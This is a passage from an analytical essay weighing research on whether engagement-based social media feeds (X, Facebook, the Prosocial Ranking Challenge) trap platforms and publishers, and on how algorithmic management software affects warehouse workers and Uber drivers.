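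In JOPR's reading of the August code, the change was smaller. The weight on replies rose from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow each other. In the earlier example, this would raise the garden photograph from 0.15 to 0.30, above the stranger's insult at 0.23. But the boost applies to whatever friends post, so if the friend had written the insult, its score would rise from 0.31 to 1.21. The change therefore protects people from angry strangers more than from angry friends. Bier's estimate of its effect comes from inside the company.

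X continues to adjust its ranking formula. Mick found that by early December 2026, X's code had labels for posts that fish for replies. According to their description, such posts would get no credit for predicted replies. One switch was missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force. The audits describe feeds from 2023 and 2024, and an audit today might find less hostility.

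There is strong evidence that, in those years, engagement ranking on this platform selected political posts that were angrier than the ones people would have seen from the accounts they chose to follow, and that people said they valued less. Milli and colleagues compared feeds for the same person at the same moment, and Epstein and colleagues found a similar mismatch more than a year later using a different method.

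### Turning the algorithm off, and turning it on

Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after reading a tweet. A tweet can annoy somebody for a minute without changing what they think about politics, so testing for a longer effect requires giving people a different feed for weeks.

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one for randomly chosen users. The political content in those users' feeds changed substantially, and they engaged less with the platforms. But the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

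Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that this result shows only that turning an algorithm off has little political influence. Many people took it to mean that the algorithms themselves had little influence, but nearly everyone in such an experiment has already used the algorithm for years, and any lasting effects would remain after it is turned off.

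X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so researchers could test the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds, without X's involvement, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 1,200 had started on the chronological feed. The estimated effect of turning the algorithm on comes entirely from comparisons within this group.

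The table gives the change, in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed on the feed they already had.

| | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans favour | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

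All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. The issues that Republicans favour included inflation, immigration and crime. Neither switch had any detectable effect on which party people supported, how hostile they felt toward the other party or how satisfied they were with their lives.

The 4.7-point figure is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.7 to 8.7, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice as large. The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which is better evidence of an effect because it reduces the risk of picking out a lucky result. The index moved in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a shift at least that large only about four times in a thousand.

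The lack of any effect on hostility between parties is harder to reconcile with the earlier audit, in which the algorithm's tweets made people feel worse about the other side. That feeling may fade within hours. People's feelings about the two parties may also be too settled for seven weeks of tweets to change, although feeds that researchers deliberately re-ranked have changed them.

### Why turning it off changed nothing

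Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two columns to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 percent more from political activists than the chronological feed did. Some users who had just switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to follow, and a chronological feed shows everything those accounts post.

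Following a few accounts found through an algorithmic feed can greatly change what a user sees, even after he turns the algorithm off. Suppose a man follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day, and the algorithm shows him posts by 5 activists who each post 20 times a day. If he follows the activists and then returns to the chronological feed, they will write half of the 200 posts he could see there each day.

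The researchers found a milder version of this in their data. They worked out what each user's chronological feed contained at the end of the experiment, or would have contained if they had been using it. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed had 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not been switched. Among users who had started on the algorithmic feed, turning it off had no significant effect on which kinds of accounts they followed.

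But the two groups of users also differed from the start. The algorithmic feed is the default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen to use it. They were slightly older and more likely to have a degree and to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but no survey recorded everything that might matter. People who want control over what they read may also react more strongly when they lose that control.

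Gauthier and colleagues call the effect "persistent" on indirect evidence. They surveyed people at the end of the seven weeks, when those assigned to the algorithm were still supposed to be using it. They base their inference that the change in attitudes would last on the accounts people followed and the lack of change among those who turned the algorithm off. A more direct test would turn the algorithm on for seven weeks, turn it off and survey the same people six months later. Until somebody does this, the evidence that feeds have a lasting effect on attitudes is suggestive but weak.

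The results may also depend on who owned the platform. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the tweets that Milli and colleagues had collected a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. In a politically balanced sample of 376 participants, Musk's account appeared in 94 people's chronological feeds and 179 people's algorithmic feeds. The algorithm made right-leaning accounts more visible, but this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating the accounts' posts were, whether Musk replied to or retweeted the accounts, and whether the accounts were verified.

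If agitating posts spread because they win engagement, any platform that ranks by engagement may have the same problem. If posts spread because the owner notices them, the algorithm is transferring influence to one man, and another platform could behave differently. Gauthier and colleagues mention an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company, so his ownership is probably not the whole explanation.

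The experiment is evidence that the algorithm influenced users' opinions, which is a weaker claim than that it made the platform worse for them. A change of opinion is not in itself a harm. Somebody who comes to care more about crime after seven weeks on X may think she is better informed than before, and a conservative reader may agree. The drop in posts from news organisations gives some reason to doubt this, but the experiment did not test whether people's beliefs had become less accurate.

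The people who received the most unwanted posts also don't seem to be the ones who changed their minds. Epstein and colleagues found the largest mismatch among Democrats, but in the X experiment the shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly changed. The samples were too small and too different for a firm comparison, but the results suggest that a feed can fail its users in two ways, by provoking people who disagree with a post and by persuading those who were already inclined to agree.

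### Effects beyond the individual user

All of these experiments changed the feed for some individuals and left the rest of the platform unchanged. They therefore have the same weakness as the earlier comparison between sensational and sober newspapers, because damage that falls on both groups cancels out.

Writers on X know which posts spread. If politicians and journalists write angrier posts as a result, those posts appear in chronological feeds too. Suppose that 40 percent of political tweets were angry before Twitter had an algorithm, and that writers adapted until 52 percent were. The audit would then have compared the algorithm's 62 percent with the chronological feed's 52 percent and found a difference of 10 points, although the total increase was 22. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out this effect. Nobody knows the real starting figure.

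Switching everyone to a chronological feed would not necessarily affect each user more than switching that user alone. If everyone had a chronological feed, the surest way to get attention would be to post constantly, and the most prolific accounts are not always the most thoughtful. Such a feed would have its own bad incentives, which an experiment on a few thousand people cannot reveal because writers have no reason to adapt to so few readers.

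Studies in which people leave a platform do not settle the question. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Another estimated that deactivation before the 2020 election lowered net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold set in advance. Deactivation removes friends, groups and news along with the algorithm, and these studies too leave everyone else on the platform.

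To measure the effect on a society, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities, for instance by switching every user in randomly chosen cities to a different feed for a year. They could then compare what people in those cities wrote as well as what they read. Only a platform could run such an experiment, and X was making such research harder at the time of these studies. Narayanan reported in 2023 that the company had dismissed its algorithmic transparency team and largely closed the data access that outside researchers relied on.

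## Whether platforms and publishers are trapped by competition for attention

A platform's managers can find out that its feed shows people posts they would rather not see, and they can change the formula. They may leave it alone because they fear losing users to a rival, because they haven't looked, or because they have decided the posts are worth keeping. Platforms are in an incentive trap only if a platform that improved its feed alone would lose, and all of them would gain if they all improved. If a platform would lose nothing by improving its feed alone, the bad feed is an oversight or a choice. If every platform would lose money even when all of them improved, the platforms are profiting at their users' expense, which is a transfer rather than an incentive trap.

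### What Facebook changed in 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over professionally made videos and articles. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe another motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

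The company measured meaningful interaction with a points system. A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text for five, and a significant comment for 30. The company then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, a post with 200 likes and two significant comments would score 260, while one with 20 likes and 20 significant comments would score 620, even if the comments were insults.

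The change achieved much of what the company wanted. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly, and in tests that August the number of daily users mostly increased. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

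### How publishers and parties responded

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that autumn to complain that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts was a list of things that almost all white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people who attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with one another about race. Articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching anyone. BuzzFeed had its own reason to complain, because its traffic had fallen by 13 percent in the first half of the year, but Peretti was describing the same pressure that the ten newspapers face.

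Political parties told Facebook's researchers similar things. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 percent. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but that "you use what works". Many parties, including some that had become more negative, worried about the long-term effect on democracy. We would expect such worries from people in an incentive trap, who regret what they do but keep doing it.

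Parties also have a motive to blame Facebook for their own choices. Stars and Stripes (2021), reprinting a Washington Post report, describes an analysis of Polish parties' posts by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender. After 2018, negative posts were more likely than before to be shared widely. But Civic Platform, one of the two main parties, seemed to have turned negative in 2015, and the main page of the other, Law and Justice, became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' fighting happened elsewhere. His analysis is better evidence that the rewards for negative posts changed than that the parties changed in response.

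Not every party was worse off under Facebook's new formula. Confederation, a far-right party with 11 seats in parliament, had more Facebook followers than any other Polish party. The head of its social media team called the formula a "hate algorithm" but thought the party was good at emotional messages. In the United States, Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) reports that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties, although the researchers could not establish that the algorithm was the cause. Parties that gained influence at their rivals' expense benefited from the formula, so it was a trap only for parties that would have preferred everybody to be calmer.

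Only Facebook could change the formula, and it could do so for all publishers and parties at once. They were therefore trapped only as long as Facebook kept rewarding the posts they regretted.

### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Facebook's weighting of the "angry" emoji is the clearest example of a harmful ranking rule that a platform could remove with almost no loss of user activity. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post investigation, that Facebook had counted every emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, and cut this to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. Staff proposed reducing their weight, but the company dropped a worldwide version of the plan at the last minute. It cut the weight to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation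 and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before.

Facebook had little to lose from this change. Users clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have earned only about 3 percent as many points as likes. The rule began as an oversight, but Facebook chose to keep it after staff had explained the problem, and no competitor forced it to.

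Another failure was purely technical. Facebook tried to demote bad posts by halving their scores, but had set no upper limit on scores. Most posts scored a few hundred, while a few scored as much as a billion, so a demoted post could still appear at the top of the feed.

Reshares were harder to deal with, because limiting them might have reduced activity. The algorithm boosted a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share it. Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health information in spring 2020, after tests in which false content spread less. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction measure. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight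 to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

Zuckerberg's condition could describe a firm trapped by competition or one that has mistaken a proxy measure for its goal. He was protecting a points total, which could fall without the company losing users to a rival. Competition was also not the only obstacle. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that political fears stopped some of the changes.

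Facebook rejected the Journal's account. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), the company's vice president of global affairs, denied that it ignored inconvenient research and said that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweighed their benefits. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The ranking change could still have added to polarisation, though Stone's point is a good reply to anyone who blames Facebook for all of it. Zuckerberg said that deliberately promoting anger for profit would be illogical, because advertisers don't want to appear next to it. If he is right, a calmer feed should be good for business, and Facebook had less excuse for delaying one.

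### What a calmer feed costs

Researchers can now estimate the cost without a platform's help by using browser extensions that reorder people's feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 American users over six months around the 2024 election. The extension changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

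Two of the rankings promoted posts and comments that software classified as constructive, for example because they showed curiosity or compassion. One of these also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third ranking replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, such as a liberal's post taking a typically conservative position. Of the remaining two, one added news from 95 reliable outlets, and the other replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

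The researchers measured hostility between parties by asking people how warmly they felt toward each party's voters and how comfortable they would be having friends from each. Across all five rankings, hostility fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The table gives the separate results, and an asterisk marks those that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty.

| Ranking | Hostility (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Users' experience (standard deviations) |
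|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.025 |
| Same, and demote toxic posts | −0.042* | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* | −0.016 |
| Challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* | −0.064* |
| Add news | −0.044* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 | −0.068* |
| Appeal to both parties | −0.011 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* | −0.010 |

The effect on hostility was small. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points from about 40 on a 100-point scale, a result that isn't statistically significant on its own by the usual threshold. Stray and colleagues compare it to undoing two and a half years of rising polarisation. They expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because the extension didn't work on phones and because writers would adapt to the new rewards. But writers could also adapt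 by learning what the software counts as compassionate, as publishers learned in 2018 that arguments counted as meaningful.

The paper claims in its subtitle to reduce polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". In its headline figures, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. Combined use fell by only about 2 percent, but no company owns all three platforms. Facebook would have lost about 7 percent of the time participants spent on it, while X would have gained about 11 percent.

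These figures may not describe all five rankings, because they are almost identical to the paper's results for the two rankings that promote constructive posts. The match may be due to an error in the paper's tables. A simple average of the five results gives a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.13 on X.

The claim of "no cost to engagement" is therefore plausible for X and doubtful for Facebook. On X, the ranking that also demoted toxic posts reduced hostility and increased use, without a detectable effect on users' reported experience. If that result held on phones, competition for attention did not force X to run a hostile feed in 2024, because the company could have had a calmer feed and more attention. Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that users experienced the alternatives as a relief. Stray admits in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's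 *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the team does not know why the platforms differed.

Users can also like a feed less even when it makes them less hostile. Across the five rankings, their reported experience got worse by 0.038 standard deviations, on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. Most of this decline came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Those rankings brought in posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, which may have replaced posts they valued.

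### Other experiments

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run only on X. The researchers studied 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign and altered some users' feeds for the last seven. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. A browser extension then moved posts with at least four of these features down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

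In this early version of the paper, the changes had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. But in the version published in *Science* in 2025, people with calmer feeds spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they responded to a slightly larger share of what they saw, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. The early version also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. A platform might therefore lose little by replacing hostile political posts with moderate ones, even if it would lose by removing politics altogether.

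George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues found a clearer loss for platforms when they hid toxic posts without replacing them. One of the four described the experiment in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. For six weeks in 2022, their browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and YouTube that at least two in ten people would probably find rude or disrespectful. Among the 742 participants, those who had toxic posts hidden from them spent about 9 percent less time on Facebook than the control group, saw fewer advertisements there and clicked on fewer of them. Their own posts were also less toxic.

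In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, readers were 18 percent more likely to open the comments under more toxic posts. But some of those posts also made readers want more money to read similar ones, so people can be curious about a quarrel and still be worse off for reading it.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports how much advertising revenue a platform lost when its users saw fewer toxic posts. In the experiment, the platform made some users' recommendations less personal, and those users viewed 27 percent fewer toxic posts. Other users saw 19 such posts a month, so the reduction was about five posts per user. Each rupee of lost revenue corresponded to 2.5 fewer toxic posts, so the platform lost about two rupees per user. Part of that loss was unrelated to toxicity, because the change made it harder for users to find posts of any kind that they might like.

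### Reforming alone and reforming together

Most of these experiments did not measure what a firm loses when it reforms alone. Stray and colleagues changed three platforms at once, so somebody bored by the new Facebook could not switch to the old X on the same computer. Some of the time X gained may have come from Facebook. Piccardi and colleagues came closest to measuring a reform by one firm, because they left every other platform unchanged.

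In the toxic-post experiment, people made up for part of the lost time on platforms that the extension did not change, such as Reddit. Suppose that hiding toxic posts cuts the time people spend on a platform from 100 minutes a week to 91, and that they spend six of the lost nine minutes on rival platforms and three sleeping. If the rivals hid toxic posts too, the platform would lose only about three minutes.

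Under a common rule, this platform would therefore lose a third as much as it would by reforming alone. But every platform would still lose three minutes, so none would want the rule unless it brought them something worth more. In the newspaper example's terms, these experiments give a rough idea of g, the gain from bad conduct, but not of h, the damage that each platform's conduct does to all of them. Some Facebook employees believed the damage to their own company was large. They compared divisive posts to fast food, which keeps customers coming back only until they learn what it does to them. Testing this would take years, because users may not quit social media until long after they saw the posts that disgusted them.

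Until someone runs such a test, the case that platforms are trapped is weaker than the case that publishers are. Facebook stopped rewarding anger with no measurable loss, and X could probably have improved its feed and gained attention. Where a calmer feed does reduce attention, platforms would still lose some of it even if they all adopted such a feed, and that part of the attention is now a transfer from users to platforms.

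### Why users stay

Users can have trouble punishing a platform for a bad feed by leaving it. The students whom Bursztyn and colleagues studied wanted an average of $55 to quit TikTok alone, but would have paid $24 for everyone to lose it. Economists often estimate the benefit of a free app by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up. That method would count TikTok as a $55 benefit to the average student, even though the students would have preferred that nobody had it.

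That figure compares using TikTok with being the only person who doesn't. It leaves out how either compares with a month in which nobody at the university has TikTok, which can serve as the zero point.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| Everybody uses it, including the student | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everybody else uses it, and the student does not | −$79 | −$53 |

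The student gains $55 by using TikTok when others do, since −24 − (−79) = 55, but is still $24 worse off than if nobody could use it. The usual measure counts only the $55 gain because it holds other people's use of the app fixed. It would even rise if the app made life lonelier for people who stayed off it. These figures are averages for one group of students over four weeks, so they are weak evidence of TikTok's value to anyone else.

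This trap could make it easier for a large platform to behave well. A student who stays on TikTok because her friends are there will probably not delete it if the feed becomes a little duller. She may still spend less time on it, which matters to a platform that sells advertising. The same trap makes it harder for a new platform to attract users, because a better feed gives her little reason to join if none of her friends do.

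People may also fail to recognise a better feed. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment in which 1,000 Americans stated their beliefs on six topics, read feeds of three short posts and stated their beliefs again. Posts chosen because the reader's own political side had approved of them led to less accurate and more polarised beliefs than any other ranking tested, yet readers rated those posts as more insightful. Three posts don't represent a real feed well, but if the result holds more widely, a platform that ranked posts to keep its users better informed could lose them to a competitor that showed them posts their own side approved of.

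### Whether the law binds every rival

A legal rule can end a trap if it applies to all the competitors at once. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, negligent in the design of their platforms, and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The verdict put pressure on all four companies because thousands of similar lawsuits named them. But a jury's award does not establish which kind of feed would be acceptable.

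California has a more specific rule, a 2024 law that forbids platforms from showing children feeds personalised with their data unless a parent consents. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from children by default. The same month, New York's attorney general proposed detailed rules for a similar law. These laws also apply to competing platforms, so a company that obeys them need not fear losing young users in those states to a rival with a more compelling feed.

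The European Union's Digital Services Act, which also covers adults, requires every platform with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks its design creates, and to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. These platforms all have the same duties, but the authorities enforce them one company at a time. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback and highly personalised recommendations broke the law. A rival with the same features could keep using them while TikTok defended itself.

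In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed not based on profiling and to stop undoing that choice when they reopened the app. The order helps a person who wants a different feed, but it doesn't solve the students' problem, because her choice doesn't change the settings of the people around her.

None of these measures requires platforms to stop favouring hostile political posts in adults' feeds. An American law that did would probably fail in court, because the Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that a platform's selection and arrangement of posts can be protected speech. Publishers and parties that reach adults by provoking arguments will therefore have a reason to continue as long as platforms choose to reward them.

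## Whether algorithmic management increases pressure on workers

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software, in place of a human manager, to assign, pace, monitor, evaluate or pay for work. A worker who dislikes the software may have to give up her wages to escape it, whereas someone who dislikes a social media feed can close the app. The software doesn't have to involve AI. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's research service, counts any program that coordinates people's work, which includes simple rota programs as well as systems that learn from data. To tell whether such software amplifies harm, researchers need to compare it with a human supervisor managing the same job, which few have been able to do.

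### From the rota to the warning letter

In a warehouse that fills online orders, software can forecast the day's orders and assign a worker her shift. Her handheld scanner shows her which item to fetch next and how long she has to fetch it. Each scan records where she is and when. The software calculates her rate from the time between scans, compares it with a target and may award her a bonus. If she stays below the target, she gets a warning and may eventually lose her job. A human often still decides whether to dismiss her. Cheon and Erickson (2025) explain in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* that warehouse managers use the software's scores when they discipline or dismiss people.

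Most workers encounter only one or two of these functions. The European Commission's AIM-WORK survey reached 70,316 people by telephone in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. The table gives shares of employees from this survey, as reported in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025).

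| Function | What the employee reported | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning | Software sets my shifts or hours | 24% |
| Assigning | Software allocates my tasks | 21% |
| Directing | I must follow automated instructions | 10% |
| Pacing | Software sets my speed | 5% |
| Monitoring | Software records my working hours | 37% |
| Rating | Software ranks me against my colleagues | 12% |
| Rewarding | Software awards me points or prizes for results | 13% |
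| Dismissing | Software can cancel my shifts if my score is too low | 7% |

A scanner records every item that each warehouse worker handles, while a supervisor watches only a few people for part of a shift. Supervisors also set targets, and some are harsh, but they can see that the boxes are heavy or that a conveyor has broken down, when the scanner records only a slow hour. In two years of research with Amazon warehouse workers, including 16 interviews, Cheon and Erickson found gaps between the work people did and the work the system had tracked, which somebody then had to correct by hand.

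Workers can argue with a supervisor about a target, but with software they look for what the Amazon workers call "tricks". Cheon and Erickson compare these to the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where workers tried to beat their quotas partly to relieve boredom. The games gave the workers some satisfaction and the company more output.

Software also makes it easy to set a target that moves with the workers' own pace. Suppose ten people each pick 100 items an hour, and every week the employer warns the two slowest. Anybody who speeds up to 105 is safe for the moment, so the others speed up as well. Once all ten pick 120 an hour, two of them still get a warning each week, so they are working harder and nobody's job is any safer. They would all prefer to go back to 100, but whoever slows down alone gets the next warning. This is an incentive trap among the workers,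 although the employer gets 20 percent more items.

### A survey of 27 countries

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the AIM-WORK survey to examine which algorithmic management practices are associated with worse working conditions. Overall, people under algorithmic management had less autonomy, were less able to take breaks and reported more work-related stress. Software that directs how people do their tasks and how fast had the strongest associations with reduced discretion and more intense work. Conditions tended to be worse for people subject to several practices at once.

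Algorithmic management practices are weakly associated with working conditions when all kinds of work are taken together. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues divided the practices into direction (shifts, tasks and instructions) and evaluation (rankings, rewards and customer ratings), then correlated each with working conditions before adjusting for the kind of job. A correlation of 0 means no association, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

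| | Algorithmic direction | Algorithmic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Able to take breaks | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Stress | +0.03 | −0.01 |

A correlation of −0.04 accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in autonomy between workers. Such a weak correlation is unsurprising, because the figure combines nurses whose rotas are set by a computer with drivers who take instructions from one all day.

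The differences were larger among the 2 percent of employees who were subject to all four practices: physical tracking, computer monitoring, algorithmic direction and algorithmic evaluation. Their stress was 0.21 standard deviations above average and their autonomy was 0.27 below. Another 9 percent, mostly in offices, had their computer use monitored and their performance scored by software, and their working conditions were about average or slightly better.

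None of this establishes that software caused the stress. About 60 percent of lorry drivers have tracking systems in their vehicles, but lorry drivers also work long hours and often at night, which would be stressful even without tracking. The most heavily managed group earned 0.44 standard deviations less than average, so its members have different jobs from everybody else. Employers may also buy such software for work that they already controlled tightly. Employees who use no digital tools had about as little autonomy as the most heavily managed group, though they reported the least stress. Adjusting for occupation and industry helps, but it cannot show what a particular job was like before the software arrived. A survey of people at work also leaves out anyone who quit because they found the software unbearable.

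The results also differ greatly between countries. In Poland, software allocates tasks to 40 percent of employees, compared with 7 percent in Greece. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), another paper based on the survey, found the associations with worse job quality almost entirely in Central and Eastern Europe. In Western countries, the same practices were generally associated with neutral outcomes. The paper attributes this difference to labour market institutions. Germany fits this explanation because it has a lot of manufacturing but relatively few workers who are both physically tracked and directed by software. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues cite studies in which German works councils, elected to represent a firm's employees, limited how managers could use such systems.

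This is some of the better evidence for the view that institutions determine what technology does. It isn't conclusive, because Eastern and Western Europe also differ in their industries and in which stages of production they carry out. Algorithmic management was slightly more common in workplaces with a union, so unions don't seem to keep the software out, but they may change how managers use it. In a Norwegian survey by Hilde Nagell, published by the European think tank FEPS, workers reported fewer bad effects where employees had influence over decisions.

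### Uber before and after dynamic pricing

A better comparison follows the same workers before and after the software changes. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) does this for 258 Uber drivers in the UK, who made over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers used data protection law to demand the records Uber held on them, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

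Uber used to calculate fares from time and distance and keep a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, starting in London. Since then its software has set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors that Uber only partly discloses. Drivers can't see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

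| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Both rows are adjusted for inflation, and drivers paid for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of these sums. The first row uses the definition of working time that the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, which includes time spent waiting for a job. Uber still pays only for the time in the second row.

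Dividing one of the two rows by the other suggests that drivers spent about 60 percent of their logged-in time on paid work before the change and 53 percent after it. If that share had stayed at 60 percent, hourly pay would have fallen only to about £21.50. Roughly four fifths of the fall therefore came from longer waits rather than lower pay for driving.

An influx of drivers could lengthen waits between trips even if the pricing software didn't. Suppose passengers in a town need 600 hours of driving a day, at £36 an hour. If drivers log in for 1,000 hours in total, they average £21.60 an hour. If new drivers bring the total to 1,130 hours, the average falls to about £19.10, although the pay for each trip hasn't changed. Drivers in the study complained about such an influx. They would earn the same money in less time if everybody logged in less, but a driver who does so alone loses his share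 of the work. Uber has little reason to help, because extra drivers cost it nothing while they wait.

The University of Oxford's press release *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* says that Uber's share of fares rose from around 25 to 29 percent. That is the median, and the mean stayed at 25 percent. An Uber spokesman, answering earlier press reports of cuts as high as 47 percent, had said that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for years. The unchanged mean supports his claim. But Uber took its largest percentages from the most expensive trips, so it could have kept more of the total money passengers paid even though its average percentage per trip did not change. If Uber keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £30 fare, its average share is 25 percent,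 but it keeps £13 of the £40 paid, almost a third.

Binns and colleagues estimate that Uber's takings per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70. This estimate should be treated more cautiously than the others because the earlier period, January 2020 to February 2022, includes the pandemic, and a year of data is missing between the two periods. Unlike the pay figures, these amounts are also not described as adjusted for inflation. British retail prices rose by over a quarter between the midpoints of the two periods, so the real increase could be under 10 percent.

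The evidence on predictability is weaker still. The researchers trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 facts about it, such as its distance and the time of day. A model trained on 2021 trips explained 84 percent of the variation in 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips did far worse on 2023 trips than guessing the average. They concluded that dynamic pricing had made drivers' experience useless, at least for a while. Yet models trained on trips from 2016 and 2017 explained 68 and 79 percent of the variation in 2023, respectively. The model trained on 2022 trips may therefore have failed for reasons that did not affect drivers' ability to predict pay. By 2024, a model trained on the previous year's trips worked well again.

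The drivers were volunteers from among about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. They resembled the wider workforce in age and sex, but drivers whose pay had just dropped had more reason to ask for their data, so the sample could exaggerate both the fall in pay and the level of discontent. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour in the later year and 21 earned more.

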